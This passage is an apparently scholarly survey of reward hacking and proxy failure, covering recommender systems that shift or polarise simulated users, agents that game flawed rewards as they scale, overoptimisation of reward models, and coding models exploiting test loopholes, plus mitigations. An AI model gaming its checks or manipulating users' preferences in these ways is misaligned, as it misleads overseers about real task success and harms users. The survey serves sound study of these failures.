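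Ordinary learning programs almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each still learned only from its current loss or reward, but the outer loop copied those that happened to invest in the future because they scored better when it compared them.

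Failures occurred even when the outer loop compared learners after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so cooperation tends to coincide with a good reward. The same correlation can cause failures without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even though the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards, and in those runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually receives either −0.5 for repeated defection or 0 for repeated cooperation. It rarely encounters the combinations that would show defection to be better in the short term.

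Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. With enough copies, a learner that gives up immediate reward to gain more later has moved on before the later reward arrives, and a rival receives it. In both tests this reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with ten learners and comparisons after every step.

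The researchers then built a small news recommender. Each type of user has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty to the service. Loyalty determines how often that type of user visits. The recommender puts an article in the top position and tries to predict which article the user will click. Seeing the top article always increases the user's interest in its topic, and loyalty rises or falls according to how much that type of user likes the article. Any recommender will therefore change its users in this simulation, and Krueger and colleagues wanted to know whether the outer loop would make it change them more.

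Over 20 matched trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Interests also changed more in total. With or without population-based training, a single type of user typically came to dominate the audience within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused extra shift only among recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate. Less accurate recommenders trained this way caused less shift than ordinary ones at the same accuracy. The pattern also depended on the mix of users being fairly even at the start and changing faster than their interests.

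Context swapping did not work well here. It is meant to remove a learner's incentive to shift its users, but it does not prevent the shifts, which happen in this environment whatever the recommender's incentives are. Krueger and colleagues conclude that recommender systems need some other remedy. Their small tests predicted well which training methods would cause trouble in the news environment, but were a poor guide to what would fix it.

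### Thirty political posts

Krueger and colleagues' recommender was supposed to be myopic, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that companies deliberately train to maximise engagement over many steps. They say that such a system exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences. They distinguish this from reward tampering because the click counter and the reward both work as intended, while the user's preferences change.

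The simulated recommender shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. The five users start with different probabilities of clicking on posts from each source.

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
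| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a rule that polarises users. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, and the reverse holds for right-wing users. They capped click probabilities at 0.75 because they thought a user who clicked on everything from one side would be unrealistic. The recommender observes only how many posts it has shown from each source and how many of them the user has clicked, so it has no direct access to the rule or the probabilities.

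For the strong left user, showing ten right-wing posts instead of ten left-wing ones loses 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 3 expected clicks. If the user's click rate on left-wing posts has meanwhile risen to q, the remaining 20 posts bring in 20 × (q − 0.4) extra clicks. The recommender gets more clicks overall only if q exceeds 0.55, which requires growth of about 3.2% per opposing post. With growth of 6.5% per post, the rate reaches the cap of 0.75, and the recommender expects 1 + 15 = 16 clicks, compared with 12 from showing left-wing posts throughout.

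The length of the session matters as much as the rule. If only eight posts remained after the ten opposing ones, they could bring in at most 8 × 0.35 = 2.8 extra clicks, and the recommender would get more clicks by not showing the opposing posts. A myopic recommender with accurate data on the user's tastes would never show the opposing posts.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning and then tested it in 10,000 sessions with each user. With left-wing users, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts for the first quarter of the session, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. For the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right reversed. The same sequence of profiling,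 polarising and satisfying appeared with four new users who were not used in training, including some with more extreme starting preferences.

The recommender showed the centrist user mainly centrist posts throughout. The polarising rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users, so no sequence of posts could have changed the centrist, and the result does not show restraint. It does serve as a control, indicating that the recommender showed the other users unpopular posts because of the later effect on those users, not because of some general quirk of training.

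A much cruder baseline policy earned similar rewards. It shows random posts for the first third of the session, then keeps to whichever source has had the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans see the similarity as a further cause for concern, because repeated training runs produced the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the baseline also polarises users. On average, a third of its random posts to a partisan user come from the opposing side, and these polarise the user as effectively as deliberately chosen ones. The comparison therefore cannot show how much the recommender gained from tampering. Measuring that gain would have required a policy trained on users whose preferences never change, as in the researchers' own definition.

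The result depends mostly on the polarising rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more partisan, but they call their version greatly simplified. If opposing posts had made the simulated users more moderate, showing them would have had no such benefit. The experiment shows that a learning algorithm can find and use an opportunity to polarise people without any information about politics, but it does not test whether real feeds offer that opportunity. The researchers also chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. Industrial systems mostly use neural-network versions, which lack that guarantee and might not find the best policy.

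### Estimating and penalising the shift

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning how preferences change from records of what users saw and chose, rather than writing the rule by hand. A neural network takes a user's history, estimates their current preferences, and predicts their next choice from a new slate. It can project how preferences would develop under a new recommender, before anyone deploys it, by feeding its own predictions back in as further history.

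Carroll and colleagues had to test this on simulated users because real users' preferences cannot be checked directly. In their simulation, a preference is a direction on a circle, and all users start near 130 degrees. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users choose more predictably and are therefore easier to engage, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving them there. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules, even when the researchers gave it a somewhat inaccurate model of how users choose.

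Carroll and colleagues judge a change in preferences by comparing it with "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under a feed that picks items at random, which they use as a stand-in for having no recommender. They then estimate how much the user would have valued the same items with the preferences from each safe shift. The penalised recommender's reward gives equal weight to engagement and to each of these two measures.

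The table gives total scores for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, initial preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by serving items that its users would have valued negatively if their preferences had not changed. It drove nearly all of them to one region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

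The penalty greatly improved the long-horizon recommender's scores on both safe-shift measures, partly because the recommender trained on those measures. The penalty also reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would probably consider it large.

In practice, a company would have to train the penalised recommender on the learned model of its users. Carroll and colleagues also did this, then tested the resulting recommenders on the original simulated users. The penalised recommender's total score on the three measures was 15.52, and the unpenalised one's was 3.36. The estimate from the learned model for the unpenalised recommender had been 7.17, more than twice its true score. An engineer with only the learned model would have chosen the right recommender but underestimated how bad the other one was for its users.

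### Which changes are unwanted?

Penalizing changes to people's preferences requires a way to tell good changes from bad ones. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and sometimes treat changing preferences as a benefit. In another RecSim environment, users start out interested in low-quality topics, and a long-horizon recommender raises engagement by gradually moving them to better ones. Ie and colleagues present this as a success for long-term planning. It would probably count as user tampering under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because the recommender chooses items partly for their effect on what users will want later.

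Initial preferences are a poor standard, as Carroll and colleagues admit. If a playlist leads a listener to love jazz, a penalty based on distance from her initial tastes would count this against the playlist. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to a proposal to reward a recommender according to a fixed model of the user's preferences. If the user became interested in politics independently of the recommender, the system would keep withholding political articles.

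The random feed allows for some change, but it is not neutral either. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users with a random feed drifted from their starting point towards the region opposite the one the long-horizon recommender favoured. The researchers would like to know how people's preferences would develop if they could see all the available content and fully control what they chose, but nobody can collect data on such people. They therefore defend their safe shifts only as a cautious choice, which will sometimes penalise a harmless recommender.

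Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the system's incentive to change people than give it an incentive to keep them the same, because they do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence. Their approach avoids having to label each change as good or bad, but removing the incentive can be hard, as the failure of context swapping in their news environment shows. Even a recommender with no such incentive can still change its users by accident.

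In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) measure how strongly a recommender influences people, without judging which changes are good. They use deliberately simple test users. One always accepts the top recommendation and has no tastes, so any trend in what that user consumes must come from the recommender. Others have a preference, such as for popular items, whose strength can be adjusted to show how much the system amplifies what a user already likes. These users are designed to test the recommender, not to be realistic. Audits that follow every recommendation can find far more drift towards extreme content than studies of real people do, a discrepancy known as the amplification paradox.

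### Writing welfare into the simulation

The designers of a simulation can also define exactly what makes its users better off, which is easier when the users' tastes stay fixed. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, simulate 250 people who choose a leisure activity after work each day in an artificial city. A person's welfare from an outing is the enjoyment of the activity minus the time and money spent getting there. An ordinary recommender ranks places by signals such as ratings, popularity and proximity, and may recommend a good restaurant that isn't worth the trip through heavy traffic.

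Uğurel and Yabe added filters that allow a recommendation only if it is likely enough to benefit the user. One filter requires a minimum probability that the outing will be worthwhile. Another estimates the user's regret, meaning how much better the best available option would have been, and blocks the recommendation if the regret is too high. If nothing passes, the system makes no recommendation and people choose for themselves. The simulation ran for 60 days with five random seeds, and the researchers measured welfare on the last day.

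| System | Average welfare per trip | Trips not worth their cost | Users worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The ordinary recommender helped 43.8% of simulated users and harmed 39.7%. Users who chose by carefully weighing benefits against costs did worse with it, on average, than with no recommender. The regret filter closed about half of the gap between the ordinary recommender and one with perfect knowledge, and reduced the share of users harmed by about a fifth. Uğurel and Yabe report larger gains in their text, two-thirds and 30%, but their tables do not support those figures.

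A stricter filter was not always better. When the researchers required a 90% probability that an outing would be worthwhile, the system made no recommendations, and welfare fell back to what people achieved by themselves. The best-performing regret filter blocked only the worst suggestions. This filter also had an advantage that a real system would lack, because it estimated travel costs with the same formula that determined the simulated travellers' welfare.

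## What happens as the optimiser gets stronger

A stronger optimiser can find behaviour that a weaker one misses, which may be a better way to reach the goal or to game the proxy. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, needed 380 million games to discover box surfing. For years researchers mostly reported such cases one at a time. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out the first systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by training agents of different strengths on the same flawed rewards. They varied the number of parameters in an agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some experiments they also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

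### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

In the traffic simulation, most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The road is either a highway with an on-ramp or a highway that narrows from four lanes to one. In the epidemic simulation, the agent tightens or relaxes social distancing in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the third simulation, the agent gives insulin every five minutes to a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots enemies.

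For each simulation, Pan and colleagues wrote down a goal and one or more proxies for it. The proxies had three kinds of flaw. A proxy with a weighting error counts the right things in the wrong proportions, for instance by penalising acceleration too little. A proxy with an ontological error measures a concept by the wrong quantity, such as congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error covers only part of the system. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

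| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Effect of larger networks on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weighting | No divergence |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weighting | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontology | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Scope | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Health given too little weight | Weighting | No divergence |
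| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontology | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Smooth flying given too little weight | Weighting | No divergence |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontology | No divergence |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontology | Gradual fall |

Five of the nine proxies diverged from the goal as networks grew, four of them abruptly. One of the four weighting errors caused divergence, compared with three of the four ontological errors, but nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error by how likely they are to cause divergence.

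In Riverraid, the penalty for shooting did no harm because larger networks flew better. They survived longer while shooting less, and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting. The other Riverraid proxy was safe in the test of network size, but when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, performance on the intended goal rose at first and then fell.

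The tests of precision and observation gave weaker evidence. With finer control of acceleration, the traffic agent scored about the same on the proxy and worse on the goal. More infection testing, which gives the epidemic agent better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

Two of the five divergences also depend on goals that many people would dispute. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the goal is to minimise the patient's expected costs, and insulin is priced at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. A patient who could afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network's treatment. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. It did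 worse on the goal because restrictions without visible illness are unpopular.

### The highway merge

The goal in the merge simulation is to keep commutes short and acceleration low. One proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge from the on-ramp, slowing the highway traffic slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

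An example with invented figures shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose ten cars each have a kilometre to travel, nine on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds, while the stopped car waits until the trial ends after 300 seconds.

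| Tenth car | Average speed on the road | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Stops on the ramp | 22.5 m/s | 66 s |

Stopping one car in ten lowers the average speed by at most a tenth, but that car's commute grows for as long as it waits. The proxy therefore fails only because few cars use the ramp. If half of the cars were on it, stopping them would raise the average speed only if the others could then drive more than twice as fast.

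The example may also explain why the change was abrupt. A car that merges hesitantly holds up the highway and is slow itself, so there may be no good compromise between merging and stopping. An agent that gradually gets better at raising the average speed would then suddenly switch from merging to stopping. Pan and colleagues call such changes phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller networks would not reveal them, so they also tested ways of detecting aberrant policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which reused these environments in 2025, again reports that the speed proxy leads the controlled cars to block the on-ramp.

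### How a correlated proxy can still diverge

A proxy can diverge from the goal even when the two are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues ran individual policies 30 times each and calculated the correlation between proxy and goal across the runs. It was positive in most cases, including some where larger networks did worse on the goal. Only the merge with the speed proxy gave a negative correlation.

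This correlation is measured across runs of one policy, whereas training replaces one policy with another. In the following invented example, higher scores are better on both measures.

| Policy | Proxy and goal, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10 and 10 | 12 and 12 | 14 and 14 | 12 and 12 |
| Stronger | 20 and 4 | 22 and 6 | 24 and 8 | 22 and 6 |

Within each policy, the proxy and goal scores are perfectly correlated because a lucky run raises both. But switching from the weaker to the stronger policy nearly doubles the proxy score and halves the goal score. An engineer who had only the weaker policy could not discover this by running it more times.

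Correlation still helped predict divergence in the experiments. The pairs with very high correlations did not diverge, and the pair with a negative correlation diverged most. Correlations were also lower for fully trained policies than for policies less than 1% of the way through training, so a proxy will look better early in training than it does later.

### A large model in place of the human judge

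These simulations use small agents and hand-written rewards. Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers instead, then optimise the language model, which is the policy, against it. Measuring the divergence between proxy and goal directly would require many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this by using a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They defined the goal as this model's score, called the gold score. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies.

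Gao and colleagues optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. The following curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here d is the distance that optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point, calculated as the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the usual measure of a model's drift. R starts at 0 and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α sets how quickly R rises at first, and β sets how strongly the gains fade and then reverse. Both coefficients depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

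The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gold score is α²/(4β). The published coefficients appear only in graphs, so the values used here, α = 1 and β = 0.25, are illustrative. They put the peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, with a gold score of 1. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which equals 4 when n is about 147.

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
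|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, sampling 60,000 answers gives a worse result than sampling 10. By the same reasoning, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues point out that this curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results for a single question can depart from it. When one model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34,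 while its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

Larger reward models gave a higher peak gold score and a weaker decline after it. The size of the language model mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This contrasts with the traffic results, though the comparison covers only two sizes of language model.

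### Later tests of the curves

The reinforcement learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that the curve fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which the 2022 study used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so these data are stronger evidence that the gold score rises and then falls than they are for any one formula.

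The 2022 study found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) supplies one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller. Once K is well above ln M, the data contain too little information to guide further optimisation. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores for the smallest proxy. ln M itself explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly separates the two for that proxy, but M and its square root fitted far worse. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of ln M by only 40%, so adding data makes strong optimisation safer only slowly.

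The true reward does not always rise to a peak and then fall as the optimiser gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports that in some experiments with best-of-n, the true reward fell from the start. In others it fell or stayed level as the number of samples grew, then rose suddenly at high numbers, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would have missed the later rise.

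All these studies use a model in place of a human judge, and a policy can game that model too. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using a gold model trained on Reddit votes. In one setting, 94% of the policy's outputs at its best-rated stage opened with the same line, though few readers would consider this its best writing.

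### Does greater capability make gaming worse?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, assumes that reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. Its explanation is that a reward compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same, and a capable model learns to produce whichever is easier. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a version of the claim for agents that pursue a fixed objective about outcomes in a complex world. Under their conditions, extreme competence leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, much as stopping at the peak does in the 2022 curves.

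Experiments with language models do not show one clear trend. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They noticed that larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the share of real tests passed peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%, while the proxy score climbed to 86%. By the end of training, about 65% of its solutions passed the incomplete tests but failed the real task. These figures come from a single model size, so they show the effect of more training, not of more parameters.

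*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four sizes of a model that answers questions about images, and found less hacking in the larger ones. With the crudest reward, which scored only the form of an answer and favoured refusals, the hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Still, 54.9% of the largest model's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning. A reward that also scored the content of answers reduced that share to 26.4% and the hacking rate to 11.9%.

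Larger models may game more when the exploit is hard to find, and less when the honest task is harder than the exploit. One of the coding loopholes requires the model to write an object that tests as equal to anything it is compared with, which a small model may never find. Any model can refuse to answer a question, so extra capability adds little to that exploit and may instead help the model answer properly. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

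The judge's capability matters as well as the policy's. Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges generally produced better stories, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before deciding, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 of training for an 8-billion-parameter policy and about step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. When the judges gave only a verdict, larger policies scored higher. The judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, yet the policies trained with them had lower peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain, since a different judge chose the stories from policies trained with verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

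Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests that combine the features. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. The largest gaps between visible and hidden scores, measured at the 90th percentile, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, and letting the agents search for longer did not remove them. But these gaps also include inability, since a weak model may honestly try to build a working database and manage only the separate parts.

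Task difficulty may account for some of the disagreement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested five recent models in text-based games, reports that hacking rose with difficulty for most models and games. Fewer tasks in a fixed set are difficult for a stronger model, so it may hack less often on that set. But people also give stronger models harder work, which a fixed benchmark does not capture.

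More reinforcement learning has a more consistent effect on specification gaming than model size does. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models, where one model in each pair was a version of the other with further training in reasoning. The further training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. Part of the rise reflects ability, because some of the original models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect, and reduced gaming on at least one task for every model. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, gives their exploit rates as 0.6% and 13.9%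 respectively, but states that these describe one model family, and draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons across models.

Abrupt changes also occur within a single training run. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), coding models first tried to cheat and failed, then solved problems honestly from about step 10 to step 25, and then found a way to cheat that worked, which dominated the rest of training. This happened with all five random seeds. A check at step 20 would have found a model that seemed to have stopped cheating. The timing was less regular in *SimHack* (2026), which defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts are hacks. The onset varied even between runs with the same starting model and training recipe.

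Some warning can precede such a change. Beigi and colleagues regularly showed finished solutions to their model and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. The model began to identify loopholes at about step 103, some 60 steps before it used them regularly. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did well on all three questions hacked in 37% of attempts 20 steps later.

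## Methods that limit proxy failure, tested in simulation

Some remedies for proxy failure suit only one kind of problem. Domain randomisation guards against errors in a simulator's physics, while context swapping and penalties on preference shifts address systems that change their users. Researchers have also developed general methods, which they test mostly on the traffic, epidemic and blood-glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues used to compare weak and strong optimisers. Each of these methods requires information that the proxy lacks, such as an example of acceptable behaviour or a limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

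### Staying close to a trusted policy

Average speed stopped being a good proxy in the highway merge when cars waited on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition starts from a base policy, which is existing behaviour the designer trusts, such as a standard model of human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation with the goal, r, is positive across the states and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy does worse on the goal than the base policy.

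Unlike the stricter definition of Skalse and colleagues, this definition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal, and it doesn't count a mediocre policy as hacking if it still outperforms the base policy.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let P be a policy's gain over the base policy on the proxy and G its gain on the goal, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

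G ≥ (1/r) [P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies behave. For each state-action pair, one divides the new policy's frequency by the base policy's and subtracts 1, then averages the results over the new policy's visits. The divergence is zero when the policies behave identically. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, the bound gives no guarantee.

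If a proxy has r = 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1 must improve the goal by at least 0.375. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the bound falls to −0.375, and the policy may be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². They estimate χ² with a second neural network, which learns to distinguish the trained policy's visits from the base policy's. The method cannot always find an improvement. In some tasks they construct, a better policy exists but no policy raises the bound above zero.

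Developers of language models usually penalise differences in actions instead, but small differences in actions can add up. A base policy with a 0.01% chance per step of entering a state it can't leave ends up there in 3% of 300-step trials, while a policy with a 1% chance per step ends up there in 95%. In the glucose simulation, one policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action differences can guarantee an improvement in general. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

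They also prefer χ² to the usual KL divergence because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the base policy. If a policy spends half its time in a state that the base policy visits once in a thousand steps, the KL divergence between their visits is 2.8 and √χ² is 16. If the base policy visits that state once in a million steps, the figures are 6.2 and 500.

The table gives the median score on the goal over five training runs, using χ² penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

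| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as actions | – |

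The glucose task reverses Pan and colleagues' version, making the patient's health the goal and cost the proxy. The penalty on visits achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the goal itself achieved. In the epidemic task it achieved only 11%, because staying close to a poor base policy rules out most of the better ones. In the tomato world, a robot can earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler from which every tomato looks watered. The penalised robot outscored the one trained on the goal, which shows that ordinary training does not always find the best policy. For the language model, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the usual KL penalty 16.81, a small difference given how much the KL results varied between runs.

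Often the designer has only a model trained to imitate the trusted policy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that a policy can match the imitation and still be far from the trusted policy. For example, if people never take a certain action but the imitation gives it a 1% chance, a policy identical to the imitation has a KL divergence of zero from the imitation and an infinite one from the people's policy.

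The danger is greatest in unfamiliar situations, where an ideal imitator cannot rule out behaviour just because it has never seen it, especially if the behaviour is simple. Pursuing maximum reward is simple to describe, so an agent could wait for something new to happen and then pursue maximum reward with little increase in KL divergence. More training data reduces this risk extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they trained the language model Mixtral, and they call the results bad but not catastrophic. In theory, an imitator that asks for help when uncertain would avoid the problem, but the ideal version cannot be computed, and they had no practical approximation to test.

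### Planning for the worst goal, or repairing the proxy

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the goal as unknown. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on whichever is worst for it. A formula gives this worst case exactly:

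G ≥ rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²).

For the two policies in the earlier example, it gives 0.46 and −0.36 instead of 0.375 and −0.375. The guarantee is a little stronger, but the conclusion about training too far is the same.

Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in the earlier method. Its policies still visited states that the base policy never did, because the network that estimated the divergence had received too little training. Training that network for longer improved the earlier method, but the new one still had better worst-case scores. This is partly because the new method maximises worst-case performance. The scoring also left out any run that entered a state the base policy never visited. A fairer test scored finished policies on 1,000 randomly drawn goals at each level of correlation in the traffic and epidemic simulations. The new method had the highest average score and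 the least variation over a wide range of correlations.

A second version assumes that the goal is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commute time and acceleration. It did best when these were the right quantities, but lost its advantage when the goal included one that had been omitted, as political cost was from the epidemic proxy.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proposes using human comparisons to correct the proxy itself, which all these other methods leave unchanged. The algorithm first trains a policy on the proxy. A person then sees runs of this policy paired with runs of a reference policy and picks the better run in each pair. A neural network learns a correction to add to the proxy so that the corrected totals match the person's choices, and the cycle repeats.

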